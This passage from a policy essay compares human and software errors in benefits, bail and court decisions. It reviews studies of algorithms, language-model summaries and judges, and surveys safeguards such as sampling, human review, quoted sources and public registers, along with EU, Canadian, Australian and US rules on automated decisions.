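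A 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It compared judges' decisions with those of an algorithm the researchers had built. The law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, and chance determined which judge got a case. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the researchers could partly work around this because some judges released many more people than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulations suggested the algorithm could have cut either crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

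The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their day-to-day lapses.

Later work complicates this. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges only where they made such mistakes improved the results, but whether it was better to replace them in every case depended on how one weighed jail against crime. A well-built algorithm may predict better than judges, but courts may not be using one. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use, would have produced more false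 positives than judges deciding alone. A review of six pretrial tools found that, given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not, the tools gave the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time.

### What the benefit figures measure

People who think staff are the bigger problem in benefits decisions can point to SNAP, America's food stamp programme. USDA (2026), the department in charge, put SNAP's payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year.

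The SNAP payment error rate adds the money overpaid to the money underpaid, as a share of all benefits, so overpaying one family by $100 and underpaying another by $100 counts as $200 of error. It combines mistakes by clerks, claimants and software, so it doesn't show how often clerks make mistakes. USDA (2025) also stresses that the rate doesn't measure fraud. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) lists the causes that state auditors can record, which include staff typing in the wrong wage or ignoring something a household told them, households failing to report a job, and computer programming errors.

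It also leaves out Leila, because the auditors draw their sample from households that receive benefits, and she receives none. A state could therefore lower its rate by wrongly refusing complicated cases.

### Language models against judges

Since 2025 researchers have also given language models the same cases as judges. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment, on which country's or state's law should govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare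 to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and made some factual and legal errors, whereas the models applied the rules without a mistake.

Sentencing is harder to assess because there is no agreed right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges typically did, and the researchers reasoned that the models must therefore be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

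That doesn't quite follow. Suppose that the judges average eight years, with a standard deviation of three, and a model always says nine. The model is only one year from the average. But if the right sentence is three years, the model is six years too harsh every time, while the judges' typical miss is

√(3² + 5²) ≈ 5.8 years,

where 3 is their spread and 5 is how far their average is from the right sentence. The model is then slightly worse than the judges. With a right sentence of six years it would be better than they are, although some of the judges would get that sentence right and the model never would. A low spread is an advantage only if the model is consistent about roughly the right thing.

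Following the law, predicting an arrest and reporting facts accurately are separate abilities. The researchers in these experiments supplied the facts of each case, so a model had little opportunity to invent any, such as a brother who doesn't exist. None of the experiments compared how often a clerk and a language model put false statements into a summary of the same interview. Until somebody measures that, we can't say whether Dana's error or Leila's is more common. The evidence does show that a decision isn't safe just because a person made it.

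### Inventing and misreading

Dana's error is a fabrication, while Leila's is a misreading. That makes it tempting to say that people misread and machines invent.

People also invent details, and in a rather similar way. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others when they "hit" each other. A week later, 32% of the first group and 14% of the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none. Those students had filled a gap in their memory with what a violent crash usually leaves behind, much as a language model fills a gap in a benefit file with what such files usually contain.

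Those students were working from memory, however. A clerk with Leila's transcript in front of her is unlikely to add a wage that nobody mentioned, but a language model with the same transcript sometimes does. Human and machine errors therefore differ in this way when the work is done from documents, as most work in a benefits office is, but not when an official writes up a meeting from memory the next morning.

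Software may also make different mistakes of judgment from people. Suppose that Dana files her appeal a day late because her son was in hospital. A sympathetic official might accept it, though a tired or prejudiced one might refuse. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how three language models, lay people and legal professionals, including judges, handle such conflicts between a rule and a fair result, using six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the two considerations, but the models, when told to follow the law or to do justice, largely ignored the other. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference.

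On this evidence, a model would reject Dana's late appeal under one instruction and accept nearly anyone's under the other. Some lawyers would call the first result correct, since a deadline means little if it depends on the clerk's sympathy. Posner is less sure that rigidity is a virtue, because law students also apply rules more rigidly than judges do, and few people want students as judges. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are much less capable than those of late 2026, which may weigh such things better, but that wouldn't help an agency that still uses GPT-4o.

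### Who else has the same error

Leila's clerk probably read the next file correctly, but whatever made the software invent a relative for Dana could affect every file that mentions a helpful brother. Robodebt showed how many people a single fault can affect. Language models don't repeat a rule as exactly as Robodebt's software did, but their judgments are still similar to one another. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts use constantly. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even where both centred on similar values.

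The best objection is that human decisions can also move together, as they have in the asylum courts. In June 2026 immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims, up from 68% or less at the end of the Biden administration, and the rise didn't require software. More than a third of the judges serving in late 2024 had since been fired or had resigned, and the government had appointed hundreds of others. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, and found that three-quarters of them had become stricter, by 33 percentage points on average. The law, the policies and the mix of applicants also changed over those years, so we can't tell how many of the extra denials were wrong, but if many were, then people were making shared errors too.

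Human and machine errors still differ in degree. The change took years, it was public, and a quarter of the continuing judges did not become stricter, so an applicant could still come before one of them. If a single model had decided every claim, one altered instruction could have changed all the results overnight, and applicants would have had no chance of a more lenient decision-maker.

That hope depends on variation between officials, which also produces the San Francisco lottery. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls unwanted variation of this kind noise, and regards it as a defect that algorithms can remove. He is right that it is unfair to the person who draws the strict judge, but it also limits the damage when most officials are wrong. More consistency means less variation, and which an agency should prefer depends on how confident it can be that its single answer is correct.

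### Whether anyone can see it

A language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so its errors are often harder to spot than a clerk's. A clerk's note on Leila may be terse and misspelt, and a supervisor who finds one slip may check the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced examiners marked models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes drafting a judgment. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners were particularly worried that such a draft "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and so could fool an inexperienced lawyer.

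Much stronger models have appeared since, and those marks are a poor guide to how they perform. The worry about appearance is likely to outlast the marks, because a better model makes fewer errors, but the errors it does make look no less plausible.

On the other hand, the software is in one respect easier to inspect than a clerk. A clerk's misreading leaves hardly any trace. Nobody can find out what she was thinking as she skimmed Leila's transcript, and she may not know herself. But an agency that has kept the software's input can rerun Dana's transcript a hundred times and count how often the brother appears. It can then delete the remark about the school run, or change Dana's surname, and see whether the result changes. No one can do this with a clerk, because she would remember the file the second time.

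But Dana and Leila see only their letters, so only the agency can run such tests, and only if it keeps the records and wants to know.

### The moral crumple zone

Leila can ask who read her file, and the clerk who did can explain what she did, apologise, and lose her job if she does it again. Dana can ask the same question, but no person made up the brother, and demanding an apology from the software makes no sense.

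When an automated system makes an error, a caseworker may have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system often takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

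One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators took this to mean it was shut, and early accounts stressed their error. Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, mishandled the aircraft. Elish argues that the designers had left the operators and pilots responsible for rare emergencies while taking away much of the information or practice they needed, though she doesn't say that they did everything right.

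The Post Office scandal fits her idea even better, because the people who ran the branches had no control over Horizon but took the blame for its errors. Dana's caseworker is in a similar but milder position. She has forty files to clear and a half-page her managers told her to use, but her name is on the refusal. If the case reaches a newspaper, the agency can truthfully say that a human officer made the decision, as Canada's immigration department did about Kémy Adé.

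An agency can also use the software to deflect blame. A clerk at the counter can blame the machine by saying "computer says no", while the agency can tell an inquiry that an officer made the decision. Dana may hear both answers, and both leave out the manager who bought the software and set the workload.

Responsibility was already hard to assign in big organisations before they had computers. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Leila's clerk could be a scapegoat too, if her managers had given her three minutes per file. Software doesn't abolish responsibility, because people write, test and buy it and choose how to use it, and a law can make them answer for the results. But it does involve more people in the decision, often at a private company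 with trade secrets, and the official who signs it appears to have had more control than she did.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

If these differences were large enough, people might deserve a right to have a human decide their case. Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) retells a story that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, and she lost out on federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

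Huq, a law professor in Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible grounds for it: that people are more accurate, that the person affected should take part and hear reasons, that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions have bad effects on society. He finds that none of them holds in every case. Human decisions suffer from mental shortcuts, bias and noise, and insisting on them can make results worse. For example, Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective computer program for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer.

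He also doubts that people are easier to understand than machines. Research on bail supports him on this and on individual treatment. Judges say they weigh many factors, but in one experiment a simple rule with two factors best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A later study of two British courts found much the same. A defendant who insists on a human judge may therefore still be judged by a simple rule, and won't be able to inspect it.

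The choice between human and machine is also less clear than the phrase "right to a human decision" suggests, because people decide what a program should predict, which records it learns from and where the threshold lies. Huq concludes that the dispute is about *when* people are involved, in the design or in the individual case. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

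That would help Ray, whose risk score might overstate the danger from everyone like him. It would do little for Dana, because calibration applies to probabilities, and the statement that her brother lives with her has no probability attached. Huq limited his argument to predictions made in large numbers from plenty of past data, so someone could accept everything he says about bail and still want a person to read the transcript.

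Other critics object to machine decisions on grounds other than accuracy. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that a judge can imagine being on trial. Software can't meet this condition because it can't be put on trial. The argument is serious in jury and criminal trials, where the decision also expresses blame. It is weaker for a rent claim, since it didn't help Leila that her clerk might one day claim benefits too.

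Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law in Pennsylvania, makes a more positive case for automation. Much of administrative law exists to stop officials from abusing their discretion by favouring friends, serving an industry or ignoring the statute. Well-designed software doesn't favour friends, and it applies the same policy in every office. Coglianese compares it to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a food company for a warm fridge needn't explain how a thermometer works, only that it gives accurate readings. An agency could similarly justify its software by explaining its purpose and design, and by testing it against the existing process to show that it does at least as well. He concedes that automation would lack something people want, a human being to hear them and acknowledge their trouble, and he thinks an automated state must make room for that.

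Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply to arguments like these and name both Coglianese and Sunstein. They accept that human decisions are often awful but deny that this makes software better, because people and software decide in different ways. Software gives more weight to what an agency can count. It can record that Dana missed a deadline, but her reason may never enter the data. They also argue that decisions about people need emotion and moral judgment, which machines lack, and that people often review a machine's output badly.

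Their point about what gets counted is strong for risk scores but weaker for language models, which can read Dana's explanation in her own words. Their point about moral judgment assumes that a human decision-maker would exercise it. A judge who can spend a morning on one case might, but a caseworker with forty files has little time for compassion.

The thermometer comparison has a different weakness. An inspector can check one thermometer against another in the same fridge, but an agency that tests its software against past decisions is relying on officials who may have been wrong, as the Dutch tax authority was about parents with a missing receipt. Coglianese's test shows only whether the software agrees with those officials, unless somebody can establish the truth independently, for instance by auditing a random sample of files from scratch.

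### Would it have happened without software?

People who blame administration for these errors can test that view by asking whether the harm would still have occurred without the software, if everything else had stayed the same.

Without the software, Dana's caseworker would have skimmed the transcript herself. She might still have missed the son's disability, but she probably wouldn't have recorded a wage for the brother. The error in Leila's case involved no software. If the agency switched from software to caseworkers, some people in Dana's position would gain and some in Leila's would lose. The net effect would depend on the two methods' error rates, which nobody has measured.

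By this test, the software caused the Post Office convictions, because without Horizon's faults there would have been no false shortfalls to prosecute. But most of the convictions would also have been avoided if the Post Office had investigated those faults honestly. Both causes were necessary, so it is a mistake to ask which was the real one. In the Dutch childcare scandal, administration was more to blame than the software, because of the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

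On a larger scale, SNAP offers some support for the administrative view. The states run the programme under the same federal rules, yet South Dakota's payment error rate was about 2.5%, less than a quarter of the national figure, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Small states may have simpler caseloads, so good management may not explain the whole gap. Feeding America (2026), a charity that runs food banks, blames the errors on staff shortages and outdated technology, so by its account old software is part of the administrative failure.

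The test is misleading if it holds the number of cases fixed. Suppose an agency's clerks can review 20,000 claims a year and wrongly cut 3% of them, which makes 600 errors. Software lets the agency review 400,000 claims and wrongly cut only 1%. That makes 4,000 errors, nearly seven times as many, even though the error rate is a third of what it was. Those who blame administration can point out that managers chose to review so many claims, but managers had that choice only because software made each review cheap. Nearly all the studies of judges and algorithms compare error rates, which would not show this increase.

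Cheap checking can also work in claimants' favour. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which, before any money goes out, a language model compares a caseworker's decision with the documents in the file and flags discrepancies for an experienced colleague. Combined with risk scores, the system brought 26 of the 27 states and districts with high error rates below 6%, the rate at which they may have to pay part of the benefits themselves. At the median, it needed about a seventh of the review spending that risk scores alone would require. The simulation assumed that the model would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, which no one has yet shown it can do. It also covered only payments, so it doesn't show whether the same check would have found the two words that Leila's clerk missed.

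## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

The number of wrong decisions left standing is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*), where *N* is the number of cases the software handles, *p* is the share of its outputs that are false, *c* is the share of false outputs that officials catch, and *a* is the share of the remaining errors that get corrected. Most safeguards act on one of these terms. A ban cuts *N*, testing can lower *p*, human review and quoted sources should raise *c*, and public registers should raise *a*. A change in one term can offset an improvement in another, as when an agency halves the error rate and then processes twice as many claims.

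### Bans on certain uses

The European Union has prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include social scoring and using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether an individual will commit a crime. The act treats other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, so agencies may use them under certain conditions. Ray's risk score could be either prohibited or high-risk, depending on what else goes into the assessment.

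A ban prevents the software's errors only if people obey it. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite a rule against it in chambers. An agency that bans the software also still has to decide its cases, and without AI summaries Dana's agency would probably make more errors like the one in Leila's case. So a ban makes most sense for decisions that an agency shouldn't make even without software.

### Testing before use and sampling afterwards

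An agency can test new software on old files before launch and then check a random sample of its live outputs. Someone has to compare each tested output with its source. This kind of testing has found faults in the Home Office's asylum summaries and the Department for Work and Pensions' advances model.

The Open Rights Group points out that Home Office specialists checked only 0.3% of the asylum summaries produced after launch. That sounds alarming, but the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many items somebody checks, not on what share of the total they make up. With 203 summaries checked and 22% failing, the margin of error is about

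1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 203) ≈ 5.7 percentage points.

If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 16% and 28%, which is precise enough to show that the tool has a problem.

Detecting rare errors takes much larger samples. If one summary in 1,000 contains an invented fact, the specialists would have to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A good average can also hide a fault that affects only a small group, such as people who speak through an interpreter. Test results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

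Agencies sometimes find a fault and don't fix it, as happened for years at the VA with the missing evidence lists in its death benefit decisions.

### Required review, and Ben Green's objection

Agencies rely most on an official who checks the tool's output. Experiments on such checks have given mixed results, and the Nuffield review found no evaluation of whether oversight works in any tool deployed in the UK. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that evaluation is difficult partly because traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for *effective* oversight. An inspector can confirm from the paperwork that a reviewer exists and has had training, but finding out whether the reviewer catches errors requires testing them on outputs that contain errors.

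Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies protect the public much less than they appear to. In his view, the promise of a human check also makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software that it couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, he says, the reviewer gets the blame.

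Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the plan before the software went live.

Removing the human reviewer may be worse than keeping an imperfect one. Hotline staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. In Michigan, fraud findings were wrong much less often when officials had played some part, although the agency hadn't assigned the cases at random. Even imperfect review may have spared many people a false accusation.

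Both sides could be right, because they are making different comparisons. If an agency would drop the software unless it could promise human review, then the promise does harm. If the agency would run the software with nobody checking, as Michigan did, then a rule requiring review protects people. Green's proposal holds up against the reply in either case, because he would keep human reviewers but make agencies test them first. Testing needn't be expensive, since the trial that showed how wrong suggestions misled caseworkers in Los Angeles needed only 125 participants.

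### Outputs that quote their source

Software can make its statements quicker to check by attaching the passage each one came from. If the software had been required to support its sentence about Dana's brother with quotations from the transcript, there would have been no quotation for his wage, and a caseworker might have noticed that it was missing.

A genuine quotation can also fail to support the claim. The software could have cited Dana's remark that her brother comes every morning as proof that he lives there. And checking quotations won't show the caseworker what the summary left out.

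There is some evidence that highlighting the original text works better than summarizing it. In an experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting of the originals. Highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. But in a study of legal experts by Norkute and colleagues, highlighting the source also made users trust the software more, which is helpful only if the software is reliable.

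Lawyers face the same problem as Dana's caseworker when they use AI to summarise depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before a trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool for checking these summaries. A language model breaks the transcript into short factual statements, each with its page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks whether the summary's citations support its claims. In one example, the summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited passage included the amount but didn't mention life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient.

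The list of missing facts is the most useful part for people like Dana, because it could show a caseworker that the summary had left out her son's disability. But the checker is itself a language model and can miss the same things as the model that wrote the summary. The tool is only a prototype that runs on nine transcripts with older models, and nobody has tested whether lawyers catch more errors with it.

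### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor without hearing the other side. This ruling is called a default judgment, and it can let the creditor take money from the debtor's wages. Courts are supposed to check the creditor's papers before granting one. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the files average 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen legal requirements.

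In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy old debts. At least three trained law students checked each file, and the researchers took the majority view. In 4% of the cases, the court should have refused judgment, for instance because the debt was too old to sue over. In 10% it should have reduced the sum, and in 32% it should have required the creditor to amend its papers first. Court staff had reviewed these cases by hand, so the audit supports the view that people make many mistakes without software. At that 4% rate, 30,000 judgments a year would include about 1,200 that the court should have refused.

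The researchers worked with the court to build an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model finds the relevant pages and copies the passages it needs. The software searches the original file for each passage and discards any it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the remaining passages. This should remove invented quotations, though the model can still misinterpret a real one.

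The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with the assistant or from the files alone. Each student received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. The results varied a lot by requirement.

| Requirement | Correct without assistant | Correct with assistant | Fewer errors | Less time |
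|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt is too old | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

*Not statistically significant. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

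The 62% reduction in errors would mostly benefit creditors, not debtors. Each group made 204 reviews, and in 14 of them the balance had a real defect. The published rates imply that students without the assistant wrongly rejected about 26 valid balances and missed three defects, while students with it wrongly rejected about nine and missed two. So 17 of the roughly 18 errors avoided would have hurt the creditor.

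The court hardly ever makes that kind of error. In a random sample of 92 requests, it rejected none on any of the grounds the researchers audited, although six had fatal defects. Debtors need a reviewer who catches more of these defects, but there is little evidence that the assistant helps with this. Students caught eight of 11 without it and nine with it. The improvement was much larger for claims that asked for too much money, where students caught 11 of 18 without the assistant and 17 with it.

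Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, though some accepted a wrong recommendation on points that students without the assistant got right. On six of the seven requirements, students using it were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, so they weren't just copying it.

The study did not test court staff, who know the work better but have four minutes per case instead of ten. The students also worked from a checklist that the court doesn't use, which may have made them stricter. Nobody used the assistant for more than one session, so the study can't show whether reviewers would grow complacent. Since no group received recommendations without citations, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the quoted passages. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could answer some of these questions.

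### Software that may only grant

An agency can let software approve claims but leave every refusal to an official. The VA's software for death benefits and Canada's visa sorting both work this way. This can also give officials more time for each claim they review. If software approves 6,000 of 10,000 claims, the same staff can spend two and a half times as long on each of the remaining 4,000.

People can still lose out. The VA's software underpaid some of the survivors whose claims it granted. A mistaken approval can become a debt if the agency later asks for the money back. An official may also assume that something is wrong with a claim the software didn't approve, so the software can influence refusals even though it doesn't make them.

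The VA's inspectors reviewed only claims that the software had granted, so their findings don't show whether claimants whose claims went to staff did better or worse than before.

### Payment during an appeal

A correct ruling may come too late for someone who has already been evicted. Under American food stamp rules, a household that appeals promptly against a cut, typically within about ten days of the notice, can usually keep its old benefit until the hearing. If it loses, it has to repay the difference.

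Suppose 100 people appeal against a cut of $500 a month, wait four months for a decision, and half of them win. Paying everyone the $500 during the wait gives $100,000 to people who are entitled to it and $100,000 to people who aren't, some of which the agency will never get back. Without these payments, the 50 winners would get their $100,000 only after the appeal, and some might have lost their homes by then.

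Pausing debt recovery is cheaper, because the agency has already paid out the money and only waits longer to get it back. A pause would have suited Robodebt, where the department took tax refunds from people who owed nothing.

The main weakness is that these rules usually protect only people who appeal in time, and many never do. The threat of repayment may deter some people with valid cases from appealing. The rules also don't help someone like Leila, whose first claim was refused, because she had no earlier benefit to keep. An agency could instead delay every cut or recovery until an official has confirmed the facts, which would protect people who don't know how to appeal. No trial seems to have measured the effect of such pauses, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on the harm in cases like Maya's.

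### What a public register leaves out

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that people can find out about a system and challenge it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The researchers worked with four city staff, two people from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who handles complaints against the city, and two from civil society groups. Six of these eight drew maps of who controls the system and who hears about its failures. The researchers then used a method from industrial safety to work out how the system could go wrong.

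They described four possible failures, none of which they observed in practice.

- Avola uses out-of-date personal data, and the caseworker trusts the result because the software "implements the law", so someone eligible is refused.
- The city deals with each complaint separately, nobody notices a pattern, and the developer never corrects the fault.
- An ombudsman investigates but can't find out what the "legal tests" of the software involved.
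- Campaigners consider going to court but can't get figures on errors to support their case.

Most of this was not in the register. The entry stated that the city had assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it had found. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence of rights violations in it. But nobody had tracked Avola's error rate. The person who filled in the form answered a question about how the city measured errors by writing that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

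That answer is stronger evidence than any of the four scenarios because it concerns something the city did. An office that doesn't count errors has no basis for calling them marginal. The study is small and covers one tool, so it can't show how common this is. Registers may still help by making officials list their systems and think about the risks. de Troya and colleagues also suggest registers are more useful to ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners than to claimants. Dana is unlikely to read a register, but a campaigner who does could ask how often the summaries are wrong.

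### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for agencies that use high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, policing, migration and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

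The duties will cover systems already in use on the new start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launches a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting these duties, and a private insurer's existing tool could stay exempt indefinitely.

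The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Developers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. The article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, so a developer may try to comply with little more than an on-screen warning. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but governments can drop the second check in policing, migration and asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate.

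The agency's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people that it is using the system to make or assist a decision about them.

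Six months is a short time to keep logs that someone may need as evidence. Maya's council, for example, took three years to admit its mistake. Public authorities must also use only registered systems, but the entries for policing, migration and asylum will go into a non-public part of the EU database.

The act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

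### Canada

Canada's rules already apply, and they are broader. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system, including simple rule-based software, that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. If Dana had applied to a Canadian federal department, the directive would very likely have covered the tool that wrote her half-page.

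The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to assess a system's impact before putting it into use, publish the results, update them when the system changes, and tell people in advance that decisions are automated. The assessment produces a score from one to four. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review any system that scores two or more. For systems that score three or four, a human must make the final decision. The government has revised the directive several times, and its *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to it.

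Each department answers the questionnaire about its own system, which is a weakness because the answers help to determine how much scrutiny the system gets. The immigration department, for example, rated its visa sorting as having little or no effect on people's rights. The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind the provinces, which run most welfare programmes.

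### Australia

The royal commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government. Agencies would explain their systems in plain language, people would have a clear way to seek review, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

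A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. Government agencies and larger companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that contribute substantially and directly to a decision a person makes. Because a privacy policy is a general document, the shop assistant might have learned from it that the department used tax data, but not that it had averaged hers.

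### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum giving federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision, so an agency could argue that an AI-written summary is only background. It also doesn't bind the states, which run food stamps and unemployment insurance.

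Health insurance has more specific rules. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them. California has allowed only doctors and other qualified health professionals to refuse care as medically unnecessary since January 2025. As with other required reviews, though, a doctor can sign a refusal without reading the file.

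State AI laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January, has one of the most demanding definitions of human review anywhere. But it exempts summarising tools, so it probably wouldn't cover the software that produced a made-up wage for Dana's brother, even if she lived in Colorado.
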